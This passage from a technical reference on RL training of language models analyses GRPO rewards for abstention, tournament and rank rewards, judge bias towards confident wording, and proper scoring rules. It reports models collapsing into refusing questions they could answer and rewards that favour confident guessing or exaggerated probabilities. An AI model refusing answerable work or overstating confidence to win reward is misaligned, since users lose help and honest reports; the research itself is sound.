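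Gao and colleagues then trained Llama on Natural Questions. With a right-or-wrong reward, abstentions disappeared early and accuracy rose steadily. With a penalty of 1, abstentions rose quickly and accuracy fell. They tried batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained every time. All its rewards were then zero, so it stopped learning, which they call the "abstention trap".

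Their final models did not all end up completely silent. The results on Natural Questions were:

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| | Penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
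| | Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
| | Penalty of 1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |

The penalty itself partly explains the slide, which Gao and colleagues attribute to a structural bias from the groups without a right answer. With a penalty of 1, a model should abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%. Before training, Llama got about 41% of its attempts right and Qwen about 34%. Scored with that penalty, both models did better after training with it than after training with the right-or-wrong reward.

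The penalty can keep models from learning answers they could have learned to give. With the right-or-wrong reward, Llama answered every question and reached 56.3% correct. With the penalty, it reached only 34.9% correct, lower than before training. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the model learns to abstain but can't learn which answer is right. A model that starts abstaining early therefore misses the chance to improve on questions that were not yet worth answering.

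### How much weight each question gets

Questions also differ in how strongly they affect the model. With a right-or-wrong reward and groups of eight, the advantages are:

| Right answers in the group | Right answer, centred | Right answer, divided | Wrong answer, centred | Wrong answer, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.73 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
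| 7 | 0.125 | 0.38 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

Subtracting the group's mean reward gives a lone right answer 1.75 times the advantage of a right answer in an evenly split group. Dividing the result by the spread raises that ratio to 2.65. Division therefore increases the reward for a rare right answer on a hard question and the penalty for a rare mistake on an easy one.

Liu and colleagues pointed out this reweighting by difficulty when they proposed Dr. GRPO, as Bottman and Oblomkov note.

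The effect on a hard question's total weight is smaller than the table suggests, because most groups on such a question contain no right answer and produce no update. One way to measure a question's weight is to add up the positive advantages in its groups and average over all groups, including those that produce no update. By this measure, a question with q = 0.05 gets 19% of the weight of one with q = 0.5 under centring. Division raises this to 25% in groups of eight and to 44% in very large groups. (These are elementary calculations, not published results.)

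Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, raise the seemingly opposite concern that right answers to hard questions get too little credit. They studied right-or-wrong rewards and counted only groups with both right and wrong answers, since the model learns nothing from the others.

Suppose q, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is 0.05. A right answer then scores 0.95 above the model's true average on that question. But a mixed group of eight has at least one right answer, so its average is at least 0.125, and a right answer's centred advantage in such groups averages only 0.83. On easy questions, the average of a mixed group is too low instead, so wrong answers get too small a penalty.

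Yang and colleagues prove that this error always has the same direction when q is below 1/G or above (G − 1)/G. Between those limits, the direction depends on the sample. If hard questions are distributed evenly between q = 0 and q = 0.5, groups of up to eight underestimate the advantage more than 63% of the time. Dividing by the spread doesn't remove the bias.

This bias doesn't change the break-even point for abstaining. Yang and colleagues state that it averages out to zero once the unanimous groups are included. Centring in groups of eight multiplies every expected difference between responses by 7/8, which almost exactly explains the shortfall for a right answer to a hard question, since 0.95 × 7/8 is 0.83.

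The proposed correction gives hard questions more weight and improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. Those tests rewarded right answers but had no separate reward for abstaining. When training penalizes errors, a correction that increased only the advantages of right answers to hard questions would reinforce lucky guesses more strongly.

### How hard questions can silence easy ones

Che and colleagues prove that if a model could adjust its chance of attempting each question independently, training with centred rewards would teach it to answer questions with q above t\* and abstain on those with q below t\*. The exception is a narrow band around t\*, where the pull towards the starting model can change the decision.

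Part of what a real model learns is a general tendency to answer rather than abstain, and an update from one question shifts that tendency for all the others. If the model attempts every question equally often, the tendency to answer falls whenever the average q is below t\*, even if q is well above t\* for many of the questions.

For example, suppose a training set mixes easy questions with q = 0.95 and hard ones with q = 0.25. An elementary calculation gives the share of easy questions needed to keep the shared tendency from falling:

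| Error penalty λ | Break-even t\* | Easy questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 71% |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | 81% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 93% |

This table assumes the rewards are only centred. If they are also divided by their spread, and attempts are rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, so the share would be 36% in every row.

Che and colleagues show that the fall can continue until the model refuses nearly everything. Their proof assumes that the model can choose to abstain during training, that answering every question would lose points on average, and that the model decides whether to answer based on a signal of limited strength shared by all questions.

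The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model acts as an anchor and might be expected to stop the slide. To see why it doesn't, let h be the probability of an attempt and let v = log(h/(1 − h)) be its log-odds, which start at v₀. If the model treats all questions alike, the push on v is

h(1 − h) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the average reward of an attempt and β is the strength of the anchor. The reward and the anchor are both multiplied by h(1 − h), which shrinks towards zero as attempts disappear. This shared factor is 250 times smaller at an attempt rate of 0.1% than at 50%. The gap v − v₀ widens as attempts disappear, but far too slowly to make up for that. The anchor therefore fades along with the reward signal and can't pull the model back.

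If 20% of the questions in the example are easy and λ = 4.5, an attempt loses 2.36 points on average. Che and colleagues cite 0.001 to 0.05 as typical values of β. Even at 0.05, if a model started by answering 88% of the time, its attempt rate would have to fall to about one in 10²⁰ before the anchor balanced the reward.

The total penalty for drifting is also small. Going from attempting 88% of questions to attempting none adds a penalty of β × log(1/0.12), or about 0.11 points at β = 0.05. By doing so, the model avoids an average loss of about 2.1 points.

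Some developers add a bonus for varied responses to keep a model exploring, but this bonus fades in the same way. Che and colleagues found that reversing the usual measure of drift would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the attempt rate approached zero. This would keep the attempt rate above a floor roughly proportional to β.

In this situation, answering everything scores below zero and refusing everything scores exactly zero, so the average reward rises as the model collapses into refusing every question. A developer who watched only the reward curve would think training was going well. Tracking coverage, the share of questions the model attempts, would show the collapse.

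In simulations, Che and colleagues used equal numbers of questions with q = 0.9 and q = 0.2, for an average q of 0.55. With a penalty of 1, the simulated model learned to answer the right questions. With a penalty of 4.5, it ended up answering none, even when its signal was good enough that the best policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions.

A model can recover from such a collapse if it learns to tell easy questions from hard ones, because the easy ones can lead it to attempt more answers again. When Che and colleagues removed the limit on the signal's strength, the simulated model recovered fully. With a limited, weak signal, it was still not attempting answers after a run a thousand times as long. A simulation can't show which case is closer to a real language model, so the researchers also trained two real models.

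### Two models that stopped answering

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions. Of the training questions, 80% were hard, with measured accuracy between 15% and 35%, and 20% were easy, with accuracy of at least 90%. The break-even point was 0.82. The model's first token had to signal either an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could read the probability of an attempt directly. They used RLOO, so division by the spread did not affect the results.

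A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else the same, including the anchor and the random numbers. If the hard questions were causing the model to stop answering easy ones, the model in the control run should keep answering them.

The table shows the median probability of attempting an easy question that was not in the training set:

| Run | Start | Step 10 | End |
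|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, three runs | 1.00 | below 0.01 | below 0.0001 |
| Their controls | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 billion parameters, one run | 0.56 | collapsed | 1.00 |
| Its control | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

When the researchers forced the smaller model to answer the same easy questions, it got between 94% and 97% right at every checkpoint, so it had not lost the ability to answer them. As the formula predicts, the reward and anchor gradients had both vanished by the end of training. The reward gradient was zero, compared with 108 at the same step in a control run, and the anchor gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

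The larger model's attempt probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. The median returned to 1.00, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still often refused some easy questions. This recovery fits the prediction that a model can recover once it distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. It came so late that a developer with a shorter training run would have missed it.

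The controls are strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse in these runs, but it is less clear how often the collapse would happen elsewhere. Che and colleagues deliberately chose a mix whose average q was far below t\*, used only one family of models, and didn't test letting the model refuse in its own words instead of forcing a choice at the first token.

### Why some models keep answering

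Wei and colleagues reduced errors with a penalty of 1 and saw no runaway refusal. Pan and colleagues reported similar success in 2026 with TIAR, which bases the credit for abstaining on how often the model's sampled answers are right. Che and colleagues give two reasons why these results don't contradict theirs. A penalty of 1 requires an average q of only 0.5, which the training data may have met because the researchers had selected the questions or supplied documents. Even if the average was lower, a rising reward would not rule out a collapse, because a collapse also raises the reward.

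The published figures partly support the explanation about average accuracy. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Llama model got about 41% of its attempts right across four test sets, even with documents, which is below the break-even point of 50%. After training with a penalty of 1, a model got 56.6% of all questions right on CRAG, the set that supplied the training questions. So the average may have started below the break-even point and risen past it during training.

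Gao and colleagues used the same reward without documents. Their Llama model also started with about 41% of its attempts right, and it abstained more as training went on, but it stopped answering entirely only with the smallest batch size. Average accuracy therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The collapse that Che and colleagues describe can happen only if average accuracy is below t\*, but a low average doesn't guarantee it. Accuracy can rise past t\* soon enough to prevent the collapse, as it did in one of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs on grade-school math.

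Che and colleagues also looked for warning signs in existing models. Nearly all the models scored below zero in the original 2025 results of the AA-Omniscience benchmark. If those models abstained whenever their confidence fell below a sharp threshold, a negative score would mean that training with the benchmark's penalty of 1 would at first push them towards abstaining. The threshold assumption may not hold, since models also refuse for reasons unrelated to confidence.

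Current models know more, but a high penalty could still be too strict for them. By the rough breakdown of its AA-Omniscience results, Claude Opus 5.5 answers 65% of the questions correctly and abstains on 17%. Even if it knew the answer every time it abstained, its average q would be about 0.82. A penalty of 9 requires an average q of 0.9, so training on similar questions with that penalty would meet the condition for collapse.

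A training set that is too easy causes the opposite problem. Gao and colleagues tested this with their own method, whose reward depends on whether a group contains a right answer. All three models below are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, tested on Natural Questions:

| Accuracy on the training questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 43.0% | 18.4% | 38.6% |
| About 40% | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
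| About 90% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 0.5% |

After training on easy questions, the model almost never abstained, and about half its answers were wrong. Training on hard questions did not make it stop answering, but this method includes an early stage designed to prevent that.

### A temporary dip and a ceiling

Bottman and Oblomkov measured how strongly training on one kind of question affects a model's answers to another. In their bug-finding task, the model earns a guaranteed reward for calling a program correct, even if the program has a bug. But half the programs in the training set had no bug, so "correct" was the right answer. Learning to give that answer also makes the model call buggy programs correct.

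If the model saw only buggy programs, bug reports would become more frequent whenever the payoff ratio (the average reward for trying to expose a bug, divided by the guaranteed reward) was above 1. With working programs in the mix, the ratio must at first exceed 1 + κ, where

κ = s × (weight of working programs)/(weight of buggy programs).

A program's weight is h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model reports a bug in it, so a program has no weight if the model always gives it the same verdict. The coupling s compares how far an update on a working program moves the verdict on a buggy one with how far an update on another buggy program moves it. It is 0 if updates on working programs don't affect the verdicts on buggy ones, and 1 if the model treats both kinds alike.

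Bottman and Oblomkov measured couplings of 0.89 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.99 for Phi-3.5 before training. Updates on working programs therefore affected buggy programs almost as strongly as updates on other buggy programs did. The payoff ratio needed for bug reports to rise from the start was about 2.1 for both models.

When κ is between 1 and 2.1, bug reports should fall and then recover. As the model settles on calling working programs correct, the answers in each of those programs' groups all agree and stop producing updates, so κ shrinks. If the model is still trying to expose bugs by then, the reward for doing so becomes the main influence on training.

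There is also a ceiling. If exposing bugs pays too well, the model starts to report bugs in working programs. The measured couplings put this point at a payoff ratio of about 2.2. The results for each run were:

| Model | Payoff ratio | Bugs reported before training | Lowest during training | At the end | Working programs called correct, before and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.25 | 66% | 0% | 39% | 80%, 97% |
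| | 2 | 66% | 50% | 74% | 80%, 79% |
| | 3 | 66% | 87% | 93% | 80%, 45% |
| Phi-3.5 | 1.25 | 65% | 7% | 49% | 74%, 94% |
| | 2 | 65% | 47% | 66% | 74%, 78% |
| | 3 | 65% | 72% | 87% | 74%, 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, both models almost stopped reporting bugs before they began to recover. At a ratio of 3, neither had this drop, but they called only about half of the working programs correct. Each row is a single run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the two models show the same pattern.

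In another run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-Coder only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25. After 10 steps, the model reported 92% of bugs, compared with 26% when the training set included working programs. This confirms that the working programs caused the dip. They had also limited false bug reports, because by step 30 the model trained without them called every working program buggy.

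The dip was much milder on two-level logic puzzles. At payoff ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the share of honest verdicts fell from 99% to 84–94%, then rose to 94–98%. The predicted ceiling for these puzzles was about 4, higher than any ratio the researchers tried.

When a model can abstain, questions it can't answer have the same effect as working programs. They teach it to say "I don't know", and it then starts saying this to questions it can answer. A temporary dip and the collapse Che and colleagues reported may therefore be the same process. The outcome would depend on whether the model keeps attempting easy questions until it has settled on abstaining from hard ones. Bottman and Oblomkov couldn't test this, because their abstention task had no separate class of questions for which "I don't know" was the right answer.

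If the ceiling also carries over, a designer can't keep the model answering easy questions just by lowering the penalty λ. A lower λ makes attempting every question more rewarding, so past some point the model would start guessing on the hard ones again.

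## Check whether the reward itself depends on the other answers

In the cases so far, a grader scored each answer on its own, and the group mattered only when the algorithm turned scores into advantages. Summaries and research reports have no answer key, so developers usually have another model score them. Some developers now reward an answer for beating the others in its group. The reward itself then depends on the other answers, and the designer may have no error penalty λ to set.

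### Ranks and judged contests

For tasks without an answer key, developers often score answers with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that this training teaches a reward model which of two answers is better, but not reliably by how much. GRPO uses the size of the gaps between scores, while Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) uses only their order. The best answer in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced in between. For example, four answers always get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, however close their scores were.

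Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summarizing, chatting and following instructions, using groups of eight answers. GPT-5 compared summaries and chat answers from models trained with GOPO or GRPO for the same number of steps. For the largest model, GOPO won 52–61% of the comparisons on summaries and 46–59% on chat, depending on the training step and the sampling temperature. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

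Some of that speed may come from larger updates rather than better information. In groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO. Choi and colleagues also found that their models moved away from the starting model faster.

Other researchers have a judge, usually a large language model, compare the answers directly. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why scoring answers one at a time can fail. As a model improves, its answers become more alike and their scores bunch together, say between 0.8 and 0.9. In the paper's example, the judge's random variation was about as large as the differences between answers. Dividing by such a small spread turns the judge's noise into full-size advantages.

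Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, had the same concern, and also doubted that a judge can apply one scale consistently to very different questions. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question.
2. A judge compares them in random pairs or groups of four, and half of each group advances.
3. Every answer that advances gets a point, and the winners meet again until one or two remain.
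4. The contest may run several times with new draws. The method rescales the total points to between 0 and 1, adds a point for correct formatting, and passes the result to standard GRPO.

They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write research reports and tested it on Deep Research Bench:

| Reward | Score after the first pass through the data | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score per answer | 38.6 | 32.1 |
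| GRPO, a score for each criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GDPO, a related method, a score for each criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Repeated contests, ten settings | 41.2–52.3 | 46.0–55.1 |

The untrained model scored 32.1. After the second pass, the best contest scored 4.4 points higher than the best alternative, but the results varied erratically between settings. Running the contest in pairs three times gave the best score after the first pass, 52.3, but that score then fell to 47.8. One model judged both the training contests and the final test, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

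### Where each contest puts the threshold

These methods were developed to improve writing, not to teach abstention. To work out how they would affect abstention, suppose the judge always ranks a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. The thresholds below are simple derivations made for this reference, not published results.

Start with a win-rate reward, which gives each answer the share of its groupmates that it beats, counting a tie as half a win. The average score from one comparison is:

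| | Against an attempt | Against an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1/2 | q |
| Abstention | 1 − q | 1/2 |

Switching from an abstention to an attempt therefore gains q − 1/2 against each other answer in the group, whether that answer is an attempt or an abstention. The effective threshold is 1/2 for every mix of answers and every group size. It stays 1/2 whether attempts succeed independently or share every mistake, because two attempts average half a win against each other either way.

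Neither step of GRPO changes this threshold. The win rates in a group always add up to G/2, so centring subtracts the same amount in every group. At q = 1/2, the effect of the division cancels out on average, for the same reason as with a penalty of 1.

GOPO has the same threshold. Its advantage is four times the win rate, minus 2, provided that it breaks ties at random. With either method, a designer who wants the model to abstain below 0.75 can't set that threshold by raising the penalty for wrong answers, because a wrong answer ranks last however large the penalty is.

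Now suppose that only the best answer gets a prize, and tied answers share it. If everyone attempts, each answer wins 1/G of the prize on average. An answer that abstains instead wins only if the other G − 1 are all wrong. With independent attempts, the two choices are equally good when

(1 − q)^(G − 1) = 1/G, or q = 1 − G^(−1/(G − 1)).

If the attempts are instead all right or all wrong together, a lone abstention wins with probability 1 − q, so abstaining does better than attempting unless q exceeds 1 − 1/G. When all the others abstain, a lone attempt does better than abstaining if q exceeds 1/G.

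| Group size | Win rate | One prize, others abstain | One prize, others attempt independently | One prize, others right or wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

When attempts are independent, the results follow the rule from human contests that gambling helps when fewer than half the contestants can win. With one prize for 64 answers, a model does better to guess even when it has only a 7% chance of being right. Punishing only the worst answer has the opposite effect. In a group of eight independent attempts, guessing would then be better only above a 74% chance of being right, compared with 26% when only the best answer is rewarded.

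Shared mistakes favor abstaining in the last column because, when there are few prizes, a contestant gains by doing something different from everyone else. That advantage shrinks as more answers abstain, since they share the prize. With centring alone, groups of eight and q = 0.6, training would settle at answering about 61% of the time. In large groups, the attempt rate would approach q. Under Chow's rule, the model would instead always answer or always abstain, depending on the penalty.

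Tournament-GRPO lets half the answers advance each time, which might suggest a threshold of 1/2. But only the winners of one round can earn points in the next, so the points go disproportionately to a few answers. If the eight answers meet in pairs, attempting pays above q = 0.29 when all the others abstain and above 0.39 when they all attempt independently. With groups of four, the figures are 0.38 and 0.42. (These are for a single run of the contest with ties broken at random. The same set of points is then handed out every time, so centring and division have no further effect.)

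A designer can add a rank reward to the existing penalty instead of replacing it. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) use ranks alone for tasks without an answer key, but for mathematics and logic they add a small rank bonus to the usual correctness reward. The combined reward did slightly better than ranks alone on those tasks. If a designer added a rank bonus of at most 0.1 to a reward with λ = 3 and centred rewards in groups of eight, the threshold would stay within about 0.03 of 0.75.

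### When an answer changes its groupmates' rewards

With win rates, the total reward is fixed, so one answer can gain only if another loses. Other rewards let an answer raise or lower the total. For example, developers who want varied answers may give each answer a bonus for differing from the others in its group, so one unusual answer can raise the reward of every answer in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* derives what centring does in such cases.

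The proof is short. Let *own* be an answer's reward and *others* the total reward of its G − 1 groupmates. The centred reward is

own − (own + others)/G = (G − 1)/G × [own − others/(G − 1)].

If each reward depends on one answer alone, *others* averages out, so centring normally leaves the threshold at t\*. If the rewards depend on the group, an answer can change *others*, and GRPO counts that change with a weight of −1/(G − 1). The weight would have to be +1 for training to raise the group's average reward. GRPO therefore gives an answer credit for lowering the rewards of the other answers in its group.

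In a group of two, each answer's advantage is half the difference between its reward and the other's. If both answers get a bonus for being different, the bonus cancels, so two different good answers get zero advantage, just as two copies of one good answer would. Larger groups keep some of the bonus's proper weight (a third in groups of four, three sevenths in groups of eight), but always less than half.

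The researchers tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. Ideally, if 60% of people there chose an option, the model would choose it 60% of the time.

The reward for an option was twice the share of people who chose it, minus the share of groupmates that gave the same answer. With two samples per group, the second term is the same for both, so it cancels when GRPO compares their rewards. The first term favors the more popular option, so the researchers predicted that GRPO would collapse onto the majority answer.

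That is what happened. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer. The squared distance from the human distribution was:

| Training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, centred only | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The untrained model's error was 0.20, and GRPO with two samples more than doubled it. Dividing by the spread didn't help. The researchers' proposed correction, Team-GRPO, instead credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward.

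This study is about diversity and matching public opinion, not abstention. Its mathematical identity gives no reason to distrust centring when a reward of 1, 0 or −λ depends only on the answer being scored. The identity does apply to KARL's reward, which depends on whether the group contains a right answer.

The identity can also matter for abstention when a developer changes how a contest counts ties. ArenaRL's formula for comparing all pairs counts only outright wins, though Zhang and colleagues use the result to sort answers. Suppose a developer instead used those win rates directly as rewards, with centring as the only adjustment. If one answer is an attempt and the rest are abstentions, a wrong attempt earns 0, the same as another abstention would, so judged only by its own reward, a guess could never do worse than abstaining.

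But a wrong attempt also gives each abstention a win, and GRPO counts this against the attempt. The threshold therefore rises from zero to 1/G. When all the others attempt independently, it is √(G − 1)/(1 + √(G − 1)), or 0.73 in groups of eight. For any q between 0.13 and 0.73, a model trained in groups of eight would settle on answering some of the time. Counting a tie as half a win would restore the fixed threshold of 1/2. (These, too, are elementary calculations.)

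### How judges treat hedged answers

A judge without an answer key may not know which answers are wrong, and may prefer one that sounds sure of itself. Let e be the probability that it picks a wrong attempt over an abstention. An attempt then beats an abstention with probability q + (1 − q)e, and the threshold for a win-rate reward falls from 1/2 to

(1/2 − e)/(1 − e).

The threshold is a third if the judge makes this mistake a quarter of the time, and zero if it makes it half the time. At zero, a guess with any chance of being right earns more reward on average than "I don't know".

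The studies below didn't measure e directly, because they tested hedged answers rather than plain abstentions, but their results suggest that e could be large. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers that differed only in wording, such as "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". One of the five was a Skywork model that Choi and colleagues used for most of their GOPO experiments.

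When both answers were wrong, all five reward models significantly preferred the direct one, though a good reward model should prefer the hedged one. Hedging a right answer also reduced how often the models ranked it above a wrong one, by an average of 22.6%.

Ranking can make such a bias more damaging. Suppose all four answers in a group give the same wrong date, and the reward model scores the most confident one slightly higher. GOPO gives that answer an advantage of 2, the same as if it were far better than the others. Standard GRPO can also enlarge small differences, but Dr. GRPO would leave them small.

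Direct comparison may further strengthen the preference for confidence. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers that a judge had already evaluated, rewrote the rejected answer in a more assertive tone, and asked the judge again. The rewriting instructions prohibited changing the facts, even to correct errors.

| Judge | Verdict changed, direct comparison | Verdict changed, separate scores |
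|---|---|---|
| Average of four models | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, the judge in Tournament-GRPO | 25.5% | 8.5% |

In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. Qwen2.5 72B gave both answers the same score 88% of the time when it scored them separately, but declared a tie in only 7.3% of direct comparisons. So direct comparison can help a judge separate similar answers, but it can also lead the judge to prefer one of two equally good answers. These tests concerned chat and formatting, and a judge might pay less attention to tone when checking facts.

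An earlier study of factual and other short tasks suggests that tone matters there too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes tests in which judges chose between a right answer and a wrong one:

| Judge | Right answer chosen, neither hedged | Right answer chosen, only the right one hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% |
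| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The larger models were less affected, and current judges may do better still. But with Llama 3 70B as the judge, adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers cut its win rate against the weaker GPT-3.5 from 58.6% to 22.8%. People who checked answers against a reference showed almost no such bias, judging 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones correctly.

There is little evidence yet on whether training on ranks makes a model sound more certain. Choi and colleagues suggest that GOPO improves calibration, but they rely on a few sample texts, one of which is evidence against it. Asked about art therapy for chronic pain, the GRPO model wrote midway through training that making art "may lower stress levels". A later version of the GOPO model stated without hedging that creative work "soothes the nervous system".

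A developer can reduce the bias in the reward model before training starts. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers, found the direction that separated the two, and removed it. All five reward models then penalized hedging less. They still preferred direct wording on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, but switched to preferring hedged wording where they ranked them wrongly. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

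## Check the probabilities a model states

Someone buying a birthday card might want a date that a model is only 70% sure of, while someone filling in a legal form would not. If the model gives the date with a probability instead of saying "I don't know", each of them can decide whether to use it. A user with an error penalty of 3 can ignore answers with a probability below 0.75, and one with a penalty of 9 can ignore those below 0.9, so the designer doesn't have to choose one λ for everybody.

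This works only if the stated probabilities are honest. Developers can train a model to state them by sampling several reports on the same question and comparing their scores. Subtracting the group's average from each score leaves honest reporting as the best strategy, but dividing by the spread of the group's scores can teach a model to say 99% when it should say 60%.

### Scores that reward honesty

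A proper scoring rule is a score for stated probabilities whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports their true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, from 1950, which depends on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

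Let q be the true probability of the event and r the reported one. The event may be that the model's own answer is correct, in which case q means the same as before. With the negative of the squared distance as the reward, the expected reward is

−q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = −(r − q)² − q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best choice is r = q. For q = 0.7:

| Report | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it doesn't | Expected reward |
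|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance, the forecaster would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, and would do better to claim certainty.

Another common proper score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens. Under any proper score, forecasters can expect to do best by reporting honestly, but different proper scores can rank two inaccurate reports differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of reports of 0.9 and 0.51 when the true probability is 0.7. The report of 0.51 has the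 better expected Brier score, while 0.9 does better under the spherical score, another proper score.

### Forecasters who want to win

Forecasting contests usually add up each contestant's scores and give the prize to whoever has the highest total. In another example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance, and her only rival reports 90%. The table gives her chance of winning with different reports, and her average lead in Brier score, both by her own estimate:

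| Report | Chance of winning | Average lead over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 20% | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 80% | −0.01 |
| 1 | 80% | −0.03 |

The forecaster wins with an honest report only if the event doesn't happen, but she wins with any report above 0.9 whenever it does. Exaggerating therefore makes her four times as likely to win, even though it lowers her average score.

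In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modeled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. This can make them look overconfident even if their private beliefs are well calibrated. A decision maker who knows about the competition can adjust for the exaggeration.

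Real contestants also choose their entries to win. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest to predict college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle. He said he modeled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows, however, that a forecaster who is far ahead may do better to report probabilities closer to 50% than to exaggerate. Suppose she knows that each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance, while her rivals know nothing and always report 50%. If she reports honestly, she wins when the likelier outcome occurs in more than 70% of the events. If she reports 70% and 30% instead, that threshold falls to 60%.

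Her average score falls, but her lead is safer. Monroe and colleagues prove that even arbitrarily many events do not make contestants roughly honest here, contrary to what many people had assumed. They also found conditions under which two contestants would be roughly honest, mainly that both have a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's reports well.

### Paying for the size of the lead

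In the example with the rival who reports 90%, the forecaster's average lead is largest when she is honest. An organizer could therefore pay her according to the size of her lead instead of giving a prize for having one. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed a payment of this kind:

own score − average score of the other forecasters.

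A participant's report doesn't affect the others' scores, so she can increase her expected payment only by increasing her own expected score. If the score is proper, she does that by reporting her true beliefs. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (2007) points out that the payments can also add up to zero, so the losers pay the winners and the organizer pays nothing.

RLOO computes its advantages with this formula, and centring differs only by the constant factor (G − 1)/G, so honest reporting remains the best policy under both methods. Bereket and Leskovec derive the same factor for groups of reports that all face one outcome. The outcome is then a common shock, but the average over outcomes still favors the honest report.

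So comparing forecasters with each other doesn't by itself make them exaggerate. The trouble starts when only the order of their scores counts.

### A single prize, awarded by lottery

Organizers often prefer one large prize because it attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to pay out. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a rule picks the winner without randomness, honesty can't always be strictly better than every alternative. A finite number of yes-or-no events has a finite number of possible results, but a contestant can choose from infinitely many reports. If the rivals' reports are fixed, at least two of the contestant's possible reports must win in exactly the same cases. A contestant whose true belief matches one of them loses nothing by submitting the other.

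Their solution is to draw the winner at random. With n contestants and scores between 0 and 1, each contestant's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

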